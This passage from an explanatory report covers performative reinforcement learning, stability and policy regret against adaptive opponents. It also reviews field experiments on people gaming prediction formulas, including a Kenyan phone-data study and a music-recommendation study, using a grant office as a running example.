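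The convoy can nevertheless make the local gap arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose it alternates between two policies that are almost fair coin tosses, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right, so that the bandits are on each side half the time. If the convoy always turned left at the first junction but still tossed a coin at the second, it would get through a quarter of the time, as before. The same is true if it changed only its choice at the second junction. If it changed both together and the bandits kept alternating, it would get through half the time. The local gap does not capture this gain because it measures the effect of a choice at one junction assuming the convoy still tosses a coin at the other.

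Prediction has only one junction, so the rival's gain is linear in its choices. Mandal notes that local and global stability coincide in this case.

The bandits could also be treated as a player with their own rewards, choosing left or right as an action in a game with fixed rules. The environment map is then constant, but Mandal shows that the two kinds of stability still differ. Every player can reach local stability in any such game. For global stability, Mandal's theorem requires a potential game, in which a single function gives the amount each player gains by changing policy. The theorem also requires limits on how much that function changes in response to the deployed policies.

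### When the transition probabilities move only a little

Global stability becomes approximately achievable if the transition range ε_P is small. The algorithm is the same Hedge update without the weight x_t(s), and the global gap of its mixture is at most

(1/(1 − γ)²) √(ln A / (2T)) + γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

The first term goes to zero with more rounds, but the second remains. Rewards can respond to the policy in any way, and transition probabilities can jump, as long as they stay within the range.

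A small range helps because, if the transition probabilities barely change, a rival would visit any given state about equally often in all the environments that the agent has produced. Small regret in every state then adds up to small regret overall. In the survival chain, however, a convoy that always turns left reaches the second junction every time or never, depending on where the bandits are, so its visits can't be treated as fixed.

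For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.02, the remaining term is 18, while total reward is never more than 10. ε_P would have to be below about 0.0011 for the term to fall below 1. Mandal's algorithm doesn't need ε_P or the reference transition probabilities. An agent that had the reference probabilities could use them, with the latest rewards, to evaluate every policy and run the same update. After it had run for long enough, its gap would be at most γε_P/(1 − γ)², or 1.8, by the earlier value-shift bound.

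### Whether the remaining gap is unavoidable

Mandal says that a floor proportional to ε_P is unavoidable. The proof uses the earlier example of an action that works less well once the policy favours it, which the paper terms a hidden-action instance. For example, a grant office might have 20 ways of checking a form and use one on each form. Nineteen of them catch 50 per cent of false forms. The other catches 51 per cent if the office uses it on less than half of the forms, and 49 per cent otherwise, because applicants then prepare for it. The office doesn't know which check this is. In the formal version, a success gives a reward of 1 per step forever and a failure gives nothing.

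The transition range here is 0.02. Until the office identifies the special check, it will probably use it rarely, so the check will catch 51 per cent. A rival that always used the special check would look better than the office's mixture, since the definition of stability doesn't charge the rival for the response it would provoke. With K actions, Mandal proves that for at least one choice of hidden action the expected global gap is at least

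γε_P / (8(1 − γ)),

provided that K is at least 20 and the agent has observed at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories. For the office's 20 checks, the gap is at least 0.0225, and the limit is about 2,080 forms.

With more data, this gap can disappear. If the office tried each check on 40,000 forms, the standard error of each success rate would be 0.25 percentage points, so the special check would stand out by four standard errors. The office could then alternate between using it on exactly half the forms and on slightly less than half. The check would catch 49 per cent half the time and 51 per cent the other half, so no rival could gain by using it more or less often. A formula in the paper's appendix gives this mixture a global gap close to zero. The earlier trials would also stop mattering once they were a small enough part of the mixture.

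The survival chain keeps its gap even if the agent knows the environment map exactly. But that gap shrinks with the square of ε_P. If the bandits stop only 2 per cent of the convoys they meet, the transition range is again 0.02, and the global gap of a two-junction chain is at least 0.0008. Longer chains do better, up to about 0.019 with 20 junctions. These are the results for γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 10:

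| Result | Data available | Global gap |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for Mandal's algorithm | Unlimited | At most 18 |
| Hidden action among 20 | Up to about 2,080 trajectories | At least 0.0225 for some hidden action |
| Survival chain, 2 junctions | Unlimited | At least 0.0008 |
| Survival chain, 20 junctions | Unlimited | At least 0.019 |

Reducing ε_P tenfold would reduce the hidden-action bound tenfold and the survival-chain bounds about a hundredfold.

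The claim that the linear floor is unavoidable therefore holds only for a limited amount of data. For any number of trajectories, some problem has enough actions for the bound to apply. With 10,000 possible checks, for instance, the bound covers about a million forms. But in any one of these problems, enough data removes the gap. The only floor that Mandal proves for unlimited data is quadratic in ε_P, and whether a linear one exists remains open.

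Mandal credits a language model, Fable 5, with generating the survival chain and the hidden-action counterexample. The two-junction case is simple enough to check by hand, as shown above.

### Stability, welfare and the cap

An agent can have a large global gap even when it couldn't do better. The convoy that tosses fair coins earns 2.025, the most any policy can earn once deployed, yet every mixture, including this one, has a global gap of at least 2.025. The rival policy that seems to earn 4.05 would earn nothing if the convoy adopted it, because the bandits would move.

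Stable policies can also perform worse than unstable ones. In the example of the 20 checks, every globally stable mixture catches 50 per cent of false forms, the same as never using the special check. An office that always used the special check on slightly less than half of the forms would catch almost 50.5 per cent. This policy isn't stable, because in the environment it produces, using the special check on every form appears to catch 51 per cent. If the office switched to using it on every form, it would catch 49 per cent.

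Mandal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, the value of the solution found by penalised retraining approaches the performatively optimal value as the sensitivities go to zero. The error bound has the same weakness as the convergence condition, since it grows with the number of states and with a high power of 1/(1 − γ). As in prediction, "optimal" only means best by the chosen objective, and the grant office's objective leaves out the fees families pay advisers.

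None of these definitions includes a cap on costs. A stable policy for the grant office could send 25 per cent of grants to ineligible households indefinitely, unless the reward discouraged it. An extended definition could require a policy π to satisfy J_c(π, M(π)) ≤ d and to have the highest reward among the policies that would satisfy the cap in M(π). As with Zhu and Han's procedure, the office would be sure of meeting the cap only once retraining had settled.

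Another problem is that a mixture of policies can meet the cap on average while the office breaks it half the time. For example, an office that alternates between policies with ineligible shares of 9 and 21 per cent averages 15 per cent if both make the same number of grants.

None of the papers on performative reinforcement learning discussed here proves a guarantee for constrained MDPs whose transition probabilities depend on the policy, and possibly no published paper does. Pollatos and colleagues mention constraints only in performative prediction, citing Yan and Cao (2024). Zhu and Han's method for decision-dependent constraints comes closest, but it chooses a single decision instead of a policy for a sequence of states. Extending it to an MDP would probably require an equivalent of the always-safe decision that their convergence proof assumes.

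## Mathematical results on opponents who remember what the learner did

The environment map M(π) depends only on the current policy, but applicants also remember earlier ones. If an office once inspected people's homes without warning, families may stay away long after the inspections stop. Researchers in online learning, who study algorithms that learn while making a series of decisions, model such memory using an opponent, or adversary, whose response can depend on everything the learner has done. The opponent need not be malicious and can represent a whole population.

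### Two kinds of regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the learner's loss in round t as f_t(x_1, …, x_t). It is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the current action x_t and on all the earlier ones. Ordinary regret after T rounds is

max_y E Σ_t [f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, x_t) − f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y)].

Each term replaces the learner's current action with y but leaves its earlier actions as they were. The learner is therefore competing with an imaginary office that used y every time while applicants reacted to something else. Policy regret compares the learner with an office that really did use y from the start:

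E Σ_t f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

If the opponent ignores the learner's past actions, the two definitions agree.

Suppose the grant office can check forms against payslips or by surprise home visits, and it tries home visits in the first month. Word spreads, and from the second month on eligible families stop applying for good. Let the loss be 1 in a month when no eligible family applies, and 0 otherwise. The office loses 0 in the first month and 1 in every later month, whichever check it then uses. Its ordinary regret is zero because, given what the office had already done, a payslip check would have led to the same loss as a home visit in each month. But if the office had used payslips from the start, it would have lost nothing. Its policy regret therefore grows by 1 every month from the second month on, reaching 11 after one year and 119 after ten.

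An algorithm can even lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that could describe an office choosing each month whether to check payslips or bank statements. If the office has used the same check for two months and uses it again, it catches half of the false forms. If it switches instead, it surprises applicants and catches all of the false forms. But if its last two checks were different, it catches none, perhaps because staff still confuse the two procedures.

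An office that never switches catches half of the false forms, and no other fixed choice does better, but its ordinary regret is high because in any given month the other check would have caught them all. An office that switches every month catches nothing and has no ordinary regret, since a fixed check would also have caught nothing in each of those months. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues conclude that no sequence of choices can do well by both measures. That is too strong for this example, because an office that switches every second month alternates between catching everything and catching nothing, so it averages one half and does well by both measures.

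### When people never forget

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof generalises the home visits example. Before the first round, the learner has no information about its opponent. Let p be the probability of the action it is most likely to choose first. Suppose the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner starts with that action, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected policy regret over T rounds is then p(T − 1). With 101 cut-offs to choose from, p is at least 1/101, so the office's expected average loss does not approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

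A real office may know that its current rule hasn't caused a boycott, but that knowledge protects it only while it doesn't experiment. Suppose the current rule has a loss of ½ every month. One untried rule would have no loss, and another would turn the public hostile for good. If the office never experiments, it loses T/2 compared with the good rule. If it tries one of the two untried rules at random, it has an even chance of losing almost T.

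People who can predict the learner cause a different problem. EXP3 is a standard algorithm for choosing among options when the learner sees only the result of its own choice. It gives each option a probability, which it lowers after bad results. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent who repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to its current probability. In the grant office, applicants would prepare most for the check the office was most likely to use. With two checks, EXP3 ends up choosing each about half the time, and its average loss is ½. An office that used payslips every month would have an average loss close to zero in the long run, because the applicants would expect EXP3 to abandon payslips.

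### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

Learning becomes possible again if the opponent forgets the learner's older actions. An opponent has a memory of m if the loss depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. For instance, an opponent with a memory of 1 can represent a fixed penalty for changing procedures.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, an ordinary learning algorithm picks an action, and the office keeps to it until the block ends. The algorithm then receives the block's average loss as if it were the result of a single round. The policy regret has three parts:

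- The algorithm makes T/τ choices. If its ordinary regret after J choices is at most R(J), this part is at most τR(T/τ), because each choice lasts τ rounds.
- Ordinary regret compares each block with one in which the office had used y after the same earlier history. After m rounds of y, the opponent has forgotten that history, and the loss is the same as if the office had always used y. Only the first m rounds of each block can differ, by at most 1 each, which adds at most mT/τ.
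- The last block may be incomplete, which adds at most τ.

The policy regret is therefore at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

For EXP3 with k options, R(J) is √(7Jk ln k), so the first term is √(7k ln k · Tτ). Longer blocks increase this term, because the algorithm makes fewer choices, but they reduce the second, because a smaller share of each block is spent waiting for people to adjust. If τ is proportional to T^{1/3}, both terms grow like T^{2/3}. With the best constant for an unknown m, the bound is

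(m + 1)(7k ln k)^{1/3} T^{2/3},

plus smaller terms. Without memory, regret would grow like √T. The slower rate means that reducing the average loss tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds instead of a hundred. Dekel, Ding and two colleagues proved in 2014 that no algorithm can improve on T^{2/3} in general, even if the only memory is a cost for switching.

The bound for the office's 101 cut-offs and a memory of two months falls below T, the largest possible loss, only after about 88,000 months. With two candidate rules instead of 101, this takes 262 months, or about 22 years. No office can rely on guarantees that take this long to become informative, but they suggest comparing a few rules for a long time each rather than many rules briefly.

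The office doesn't need to know m in advance, but the guarantee applies only once the blocks are longer than m. If the office does know m, it can leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average. The algorithm then receives only results that don't depend on earlier blocks, so one designed for opponents who don't react is good enough.

### Problems with many steps

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study policy regret in Markov games, which are MDPs with a second player whose actions also affect the next state. In the grant office, the applicants together could be that player. In each episode, they choose their policy in response to the office's current and earlier policies.

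Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that three things can make learning impossible or impractically slow. The first is an opponent with unlimited memory, for the same reason as before.

The second is a response that changes from episode to episode, even if the opponent pays no attention to the learner. The opponent might secretly pick one of L policies each episode. The regret can then be as large as √(T(SA/L)^L), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions in the underlying problem. With two actions, ten states and ten policies, (SA/L)^L is 1,024. With two actions, thirty states and thirty policies, it is about a billion.

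This proof builds on *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022), which also showed that an opponent with one fixed policy can be just as hard to learn about if its actions depend on everything that has happened in the episode. Over K episodes of H steps, the learner's regret can be of order min{K, 2^H}. For example, suppose a household cooperates at the end of the year only if the office made the right choice between two options in each of the twelve months, and gives no sign before then. The office would have 2^12, or 4,096, sequences to try. If the household waited three years instead, there would be 2^36, or about 69 billion. Liu and colleagues state their results for ordinary regret, but policy regret is the same here because these opponents ignore earlier episodes.

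The third obstacle remains even if the opponent responds only to the current policy, and always in the same way, as the environment map M(π) assumes. Suppose one policy produces a helpful response and every other policy produces a useless one. The learner learns nothing about one policy from the results of another, so it may have to try them all. With 102 states and two actions, the office has 2^102, or about 5 × 10^30, deterministic policies, even counting only those that use the same rule every month. If the applicants told the office after each episode exactly how they had responded, it still wouldn't know how they would have responded to another policy. Stability is easier to achieve because the learner doesn't need to know what an untried policy would bring about.

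### Assuming that similar policies get similar responses

To make learning practical, Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the opponent is consistent. If two policies treat a state the same way, the opponent behaves the same way in that state. For the office's year of twelve monthly decisions, the learner then has to estimate 2,448 responses, one for each month, state and action, instead of trying about 10^368 policies. If the opponent also has limited memory and a response rule that never changes, policy regret grows only like √T. This is slower than the T^{2/3} growth above because what the learner finds out about an unchanging rule stays true, so it can change policy less and less often.

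But applicants to the grant office aren't consistent in this sense, since refused households with a score of 48 adjust their forms more often when the cut-off is 50 than when it is 60. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow for small departures from consistency, measured by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a response. Each episode then adds regret proportional to this logarithm. At the earlier rates of 15 and 5 per cent, it is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

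*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to games in which the learner sees only signals of the true state, just as an office sees people's forms but not their incomes. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. People respond to the current policy and the m − 1 before it, so the algorithm discards the first m − 1 episodes after each change of policy. It then collects data for up to 2 episodes, then 4, then 8 and so on, but stops early if the new data contradict the model that made the policy look good. Without this test, it could spend a fixed share of all its episodes on a bad policy.

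Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on √T here, even if the opponent never reacts and the learner sees the true state. Under these assumptions, people's memory makes the learner wait for some time after each change but doesn't worsen the overall rate.

The assumptions are again demanding. The signals must be informative enough to tell the possible models apart, and the response must vary smoothly with how the learner's policy looks from the opponent's position. To a household that knows its score is 48, cut-offs of 50 and 60 look the same, because it is refused under both. The theorem therefore again excludes a household that reacts differently to the two. The office could get round this by treating the announcement of a cut-off as part of its action, but it would then have to learn the response to each cut-off separately.

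### What the assumptions mean for people

The public is unlikely to forget everything after m months and always react in the same way. Even if individual applicants forget which answers raise a score, advice leaflets can still list them. People may also react differently as they gain experience. The office could test for memory by returning to a cut-off of 60, but even if the ineligible share fell back to 8 per cent, that wouldn't show that people will forget the next experiment too.

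The worst-case opponent seems just as unrealistic for most publics. It turns permanently hostile only in response to the action the learner is most likely to try first, even if this also harms the opponent. Families who need money have a reason to come back once home visits stop, although some may not trust the office enough to return.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* supports a less pessimistic view of opponents who pursue their own interests. If two players both use learning algorithms that have low ordinary regret, and that would behave almost the same if the other side's last m moves had been different, then both players also have low policy regret. EXP3 is one such algorithm. However, the paper's definition of policy regret replaces only the learner's last m moves with the alternative, not its whole history. An opponent that learns slowly hardly reacts within m moves, so the result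 doesn't cover a reaction that builds up over years.

### How long a trial should last

A trial has to run for longer than applicants take to react, and the office should judge the rule by the results after they have reacted. Suppose the office lowers its cut-off to 50 and applicants take two months to respond. In each of the first two months, 170 of 1,300 grants go to ineligible households. From the third month on, 230 of 1,360 do, or 17 per cent. A three-month trial gives an average of 14.4 per cent, so the rule appears to meet the 15 per cent cap. A six-month trial gives 15.7 per cent. If the office ignores the first two months, even the three-month trial gives the correct 17 per cent, though from only one month of data.

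The right length also depends on how long the office will be making such choices. Minimising the two main terms of the block bound gives

τ = (2m)^{2/3} (7k ln k)^{−1/3} T^{1/3}.

With two rules, ten years of monthly decisions and a memory of two months, each block lasts about six months. If people remember for six months, each block lasts about a year. These figures are only a rough guide, because over ten years the bound is too weak to guarantee anything.

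Memory may fade gradually instead of stopping after m months. Arora models this by setting people's impression of the office each month to w times last month's impression plus (1 − w) times a description of the current policy. The office then waits about ln(2T)/(1 − w) months after each change. For T = 120 months, that is 11 months if people keep half of their old impression each month (w = 0.5), and 55 months if they keep nine-tenths (w = 0.9). If the office accepts that 5 per cent of the old impression will remain, it can wait 5 or 29 months instead.

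None of these guarantees limits the harm during a block. An office that keeps a cut-off of 50 for six months to measure it properly exceeds its cap in four of them. It could stop the trial as soon as the audits show a breach, but when the reaction makes a rule look worse over time, good results in the first months don't justify approving the rule early. If a single trial could permanently turn people against the office, a longer trial wouldn't help, and the office would have to rule out such experiments before it started.

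## Experiments on whether people change their behaviour for an algorithm

The grant office's calculations have so far relied on invented figures for how people react, such as a cost of 40 euros for each extra point of the score. A real office would have to measure these reactions. An experiment in Kenya measured such reactions among phone users who could earn money by getting an algorithm to classify them as a certain type of person. In another experiment, music listeners received different descriptions of how an algorithm learned their taste.

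### The Kenyan phone experiment

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app sets the size of a loan based on how the applicant uses their phone. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out how one such lender approved loans, and had then taken $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to traits that an algorithm predicted from their phone use.

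The participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 facts about how they used their phones, such as how many calls they made and how full they kept the battery. Each week the app gave them one of three kinds of task, chosen at random:

- In a control week, they received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved.
- A simple challenge paid for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers randomised both the behaviour and the rate, and a few of the rates were negative.
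- A complex challenge paid up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app "guessed" that the participant was, say, a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people for looking intelligent, married or good with technology.

The complex challenges came in the last part of the study. The researchers randomised which of two formulas made the prediction and whether participants could see the formula. Those who could see it were shown how much each behaviour would earn them and could calculate their pay by moving sliders. The payment rose smoothly with the prediction instead of jumping at a cut-off.

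### Measuring what a change in behaviour costs

Suppose a formula pays w cents for each text that a participant sends. The model assumes that sending d more texts than usual costs the participant ½cd² cents in money and trouble, where c is a number that the researchers want to find. The participant gains wd − ½cd², which is largest when

d = w/c.

By paying different people different rates and comparing their behaviour, the researchers can therefore estimate c. These are some of their estimates:

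| Behaviour | Estimated c | Predicted weekly change if it pays 1 cent more |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Hearing by text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texting was easier to change than calling. Changing other people's behaviour was usually harder than changing one's own, and complicated measures, such as the day-to-day variation in the number of texts, were harder to change than simple counts.

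The individual estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, paying one cent more per text raised the number sent by 24.5 a week, with a standard error of 16.1, so this result alone could be chance. Taken together, however, the responses to the simple challenges were far too large to be chance. A very high estimate of c may mean that a behaviour is hard to change, or only that it is hard to measure, because the fitting method pushes weakly measured responses towards zero. The estimate for lengthening one's average call by a second is over 3 million, which means that the experiment detected hardly any response.

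Björkegren and colleagues tested the assumption that people respond in proportion to the payment and found it roughly right, though people reacted less to penalties than to rewards. They also found signs that paying for one behaviour changed others. People who earned money for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The estimates for most of these side effects were too imprecise to use, so the researchers left them out of the final model.

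### Fitting a formula to the behaviour it will cause

The researchers fitted the standard formula to data from control weeks using LASSO, a common method that finds the weights that best predict an outcome and drops weak predictors. This approach assumes that people will keep using their phones the same way once money depends on it.

The manipulation-robust formula uses the same data but adds the predicted reaction. For every candidate set of weights, the method works out how each person would change their behaviour, and then how badly the formula would predict their traits from the changed behaviour. It chooses the weights that minimise

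average over i of [y_i − a − Σ_k w_k (x_ik + g_i w_k/c_k)]².

Here y_i is the payment that person i should get given their true trait, a is a constant, and x_ik is how much of behaviour k the person shows in a normal week. The term g_i w_k/c_k is the predicted change, and g_i measures how easily the person changes their behaviour. If the model of people's reactions is correct, the result is performatively optimal among formulas of this type.

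Gaming harms the predictions only when people differ in g, because the formula cannot distinguish a high earner from someone who is good at looking like one. If everyone had the same g, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount, and adjusting the constant a would cancel the shift, much as the grant office could cancel uniform gaming by raising its cut-off. In Kenya, people who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 per cent easier to change their behaviour. When differences that the researchers could not explain are included, a person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th.

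A small example shows what the method does with such differences. Suppose the grant office uses one answer on its form, and that before anyone reacts this answer equals the household's need. Let both the variance of need and the variance of g be 1, and let c be 1. If g is unrelated to need, a formula with weight w then has an expected squared error of

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the information lost by giving the answer too little weight, and the second is the noise from gaming. The standard formula has w = 1 and an error of 1, the same as a formula that ignores the form. Retraining would move w from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8 and 0.61, and it would settle at the stable weight of about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The robust method goes straight to the optimal weight of 0.59, where the error is 0.29, so the difference between the two methods is small here.

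The standard formula for income took away 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received and 0.625 cents for each call made. The robust formula cut the penalty for sending a text to 0.107 cents and dropped the payment for texts received. It also took away 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, which the researchers had found somewhat harder to change. The payment for a call fell only to 0.542 cents.

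### What disclosure did to the predictions

Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical gap between what a participant earned and what they should have earned given their true trait. Averaged over all the traits, it was:

| Formula | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

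Disclosure raised the error of the standard formula by 23 per cent and that of the robust formula by 11 per cent. The researchers give 9.3 per cent for the robust formula because they compare its error after disclosure with the error of the standard formula when it was secret. With both formulas disclosed, the robust one had an 11 per cent smaller error, a gap that would be unlikely if the two were equally good (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

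Much of the standard formula's error was present before anyone changed their behaviour. Even in control weeks it was typically wrong by $3.66, because phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence among the participants.

The robust formula loses less from disclosure than standard formulas in every version of the paper, but the percentages have changed between revisions. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported a loss of 23 per cent for standard formulas and about 8 per cent for the robust one. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17 and 6 per cent. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), dated August 2026, has the same average errors as the 2025 text.

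The appendix also gives reasons not to expect a 23 per cent loss elsewhere. Björkegren and colleagues chose which traits to test partly by whether the two formulas for a trait differed enough, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this tends to favour traits whose standard formula is easy to game.

Some people had already earned money in a simple challenge for a behaviour that later appeared in their formula. They may have had practice, so the appendix also repeats the comparison without them. In this smaller sample, the standard formula's error was $5.12 when it was secret and $4.68 when it was disclosed, and the robust formula's was $4.41 and $4.11. Disclosure therefore did not increase the error of either formula. The $5.12 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 45 cents, but after disclosure the robust formula's error is still 12 per cent lower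 than the standard formula's. The experiment gives firmer support for using the robust formula than for any particular estimate of how much disclosure increases the error.

The model was also better at comparing formulas than at predicting how large their errors would be. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard formula after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust formula it predicted $4.02, slightly below the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding formulas that are easy to game, and that it may not need precise costs to do so. This could be enough for an office that only wants the better of two formulas, but an office with a cap on error needs to know how large the error will be, since an underestimate could put it over the limit.

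A cruder method did almost as well in one of their simulations. They excluded from LASSO the half of the behaviours that were easiest to change. For income, this reduced the predicted error after disclosure from $3.88 to $3.60, close to the robust formula's $3.59. For intelligence, it discarded useful information, and the predicted error was slightly higher than with no precaution.

### Retraining in the researchers' simulations

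Björkegren and colleagues simulated the effects of retraining formulas, rather than retraining them on their participants. In one simulation, people have three behaviours, and half of them can change these ten times as easily as the other half. The standard formula has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people react. A formula that paid everyone the same would have an error of about 10.

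Retraining on the latest data does not help. The new formula moves its weight to a behaviour that people had no reason to change under the old formula, and people then change that behaviour instead. The error alternates between roughly 1,500 and 4,200, and after a thousand rounds between about 1,100 and 8,400. Each new formula looks accurate on the data used to fit it. The robust formula has an error of 6.9.

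The researchers chose these numbers to show how bad the problem can get, and the result depends on discarding old data. When each round instead uses the data from all earlier rounds, the error falls to 10.1 after the second retraining and settles at 7.2, only slightly above the robust formula's error. But the office would still have to deploy two disastrous formulas before it had a tolerable one.

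They also simulated retraining with the costs they had estimated in Kenya. After about four rounds, the retrained formulas were nearly as accurate as the robust one, but further retraining made them worse. The decline was small for income, but the intelligence formula eventually did worse than if nobody had retrained it. These simulations use the same model that greatly overestimated the error of the standard formulas, so they are better evidence that retraining can go wrong than of how much accuracy a real office would lose.

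### When people misjudge the rule

The best-response model assumes that people know the rule. Half of the Kenyan comparison tested how people behave when they don't know it. Participants who saw only the words "high-income earner" had to guess how high earners use their phones. The formula rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. On average, these participants made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts than in control weeks, though both differences could be chance. Participants who saw the formula made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts on average. These estimates are also imprecise, but both changes are in the direction the formula rewarded.

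The same thing happened across all the traits. When the formula was secret, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes were in the direction it rewarded, so many people who were trying to earn more were doing things that lowered their pay. When the researchers disclosed the formula, 75.4 per cent of the changes were in the rewarded direction.

Björkegren and colleagues explain how to include such beliefs in the model. A person who thinks a text pays w′ cents, when it actually pays w, will change their texting by w′/c. If people are wrong in different ways, their errors add noise to the data. If most are wrong in the same way, the whole population's behaviour shifts in a direction the formula's designer did not expect. People who dislike risk will also put less effort into a behaviour if they are unsure whether it pays. Keeping the formula secret can therefore reduce gaming, but people then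 don't know how the algorithm judges them.

In Kenya the wrong guesses did little damage. The standard formula's error rose from $3.66 in control weeks to $3.78 when people tried to game a secret formula. But these participants had one week for each attempt, and no one was given a secret formula for a trait after seeing a disclosed formula for the same trait. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to try things and could see which ones worked. A grant office could probably keep its formula secret for a while, but applicants who compare their scores would learn it the same way.

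### Listeners who train their music player

If people act on what they believe about an algorithm, changing only its description should change their behaviour. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and tested this with 750 participants. They varied what participants believed about the algorithm while controlling for the songs it recommended.

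Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end of the study. The others knew only that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn about people's taste in music. Everyone first listened for a while as they would at home. Before a second session, each participant read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned what they liked.

Participants who read that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it relied mainly on listening time. The descriptions also affected how much listening time varied from song to song. Cen and colleagues found such differences even among older participants, who might be expected to be less strategic.

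Experimenter demand is an obvious alternative explanation. Participants often do what they think the researchers want, and from a text about likes and dislikes they could infer that they are supposed to press the buttons. Cen and colleagues respond by comparing the two halves of the sample, which drew from the same descriptions and so had the same hints about which behaviour was desirable. Those who expected recommendations still behaved differently on almost every measure, as they would if they were trying to get better songs.

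This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to a wish to please the experimenters, though Cen and colleagues claim only that this wish is not the main cause. The promise of recommendations may also have made people pay more attention to the task. Part of the 1.9 may reflect only that one description reminded people of the buttons. Responding to a reminder would matter for a platform's data, but it would not be planning ahead.

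In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said that they changed their behaviour for the algorithm on their usual platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones later. Others kept separate accounts for different moods or used a private browsing window. These participants wanted good recommendations, not to defeat the algorithm, and thought that honest reactions would not produce them. A grant applicant who games the form, by contrast, wants a payment that the office would refuse if it knew the truth.

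The experiment also shows that the environment map M(π) is incomplete unless π includes what people are told about the policy. Participants' behaviour depended on the description they were given, even though that description did not determine what the music player did.

### Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

The Kenyan experiment took 27 weeks of challenges and a specially built app. Asking people to predict the responses would be much cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues tried this with 158 online workers and 13 people with relevant expertise, who read about the experiment and predicted how a typical Kenyan would respond to each payment.

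The correlation between the predicted and measured costs was only 0.30. Making a call was predicted to be about 1.4 times as costly to change as sending a text, but in the experiment it was 14 times as costly. One online worker predicted that people paid for each second of a call would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. In the experiment, paying people for longer average calls had almost no detectable effect.

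Although the cost predictions were poor, the robust formula for income fitted with them achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement achieved with measured costs. The equivalent formula for intelligence achieved none. The researchers calculated both results with their model of people's reactions and did not test these formulas on participants.

A language model could answer the same questions in seconds or play the part of thousands of applicants. Researchers could check its answers against a formal best-response model, but agreement would not show that real people behave like either. In Kenya, people who did not know the formula often did the opposite of what would have earned them more money. A simulated applicant that calculates the best response from the true formula would not make that mistake.

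Simulated applicants would also have to differ from one another as real people do. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences between people from their model, it predicted which disclosed formulas would do badly no better than a model that assumes nobody reacts. A thousand simulated applicants who all gave the same answer would have the same problem, even if that answer were correct on average.

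A fair test would need results that could not have been in the language model's training data. Björkegren and colleagues excluded 11 experts from their survey because they had already heard a talk about the project. The published costs may have been in the model's training data, so a good score on the Kenyan data would prove little. An office could use the model to predict the results of a new experiment before running it. Until a model has passed several such tests, it is safer to use it to help choose which behaviours to include in an experiment with real people.

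### Small payments and single weeks

The average weekly payment in the Kenyan experiment was about $4, close to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. But participants could often gain much less than that by gaming the algorithm. Under the standard income formula, the 13.7 extra calls and 17.5 fewer texts would together add about 15 cents to a participant's payment. By comparison, a household that raises its score above the grant office's cut-off gains 420 euros.

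If costs follow the formula ½cd², an office can extrapolate from cents to euros, because the reaction stays proportional to the payment. But some ways of gaming have a fixed cost, such as buying 30 SIM cards, which is worth doing for $30,000 but not for 15 cents. A small payment would then produce almost no gaming of this kind and a large one might suddenly produce a lot, so the office could not predict the increase from measurements at low stakes.
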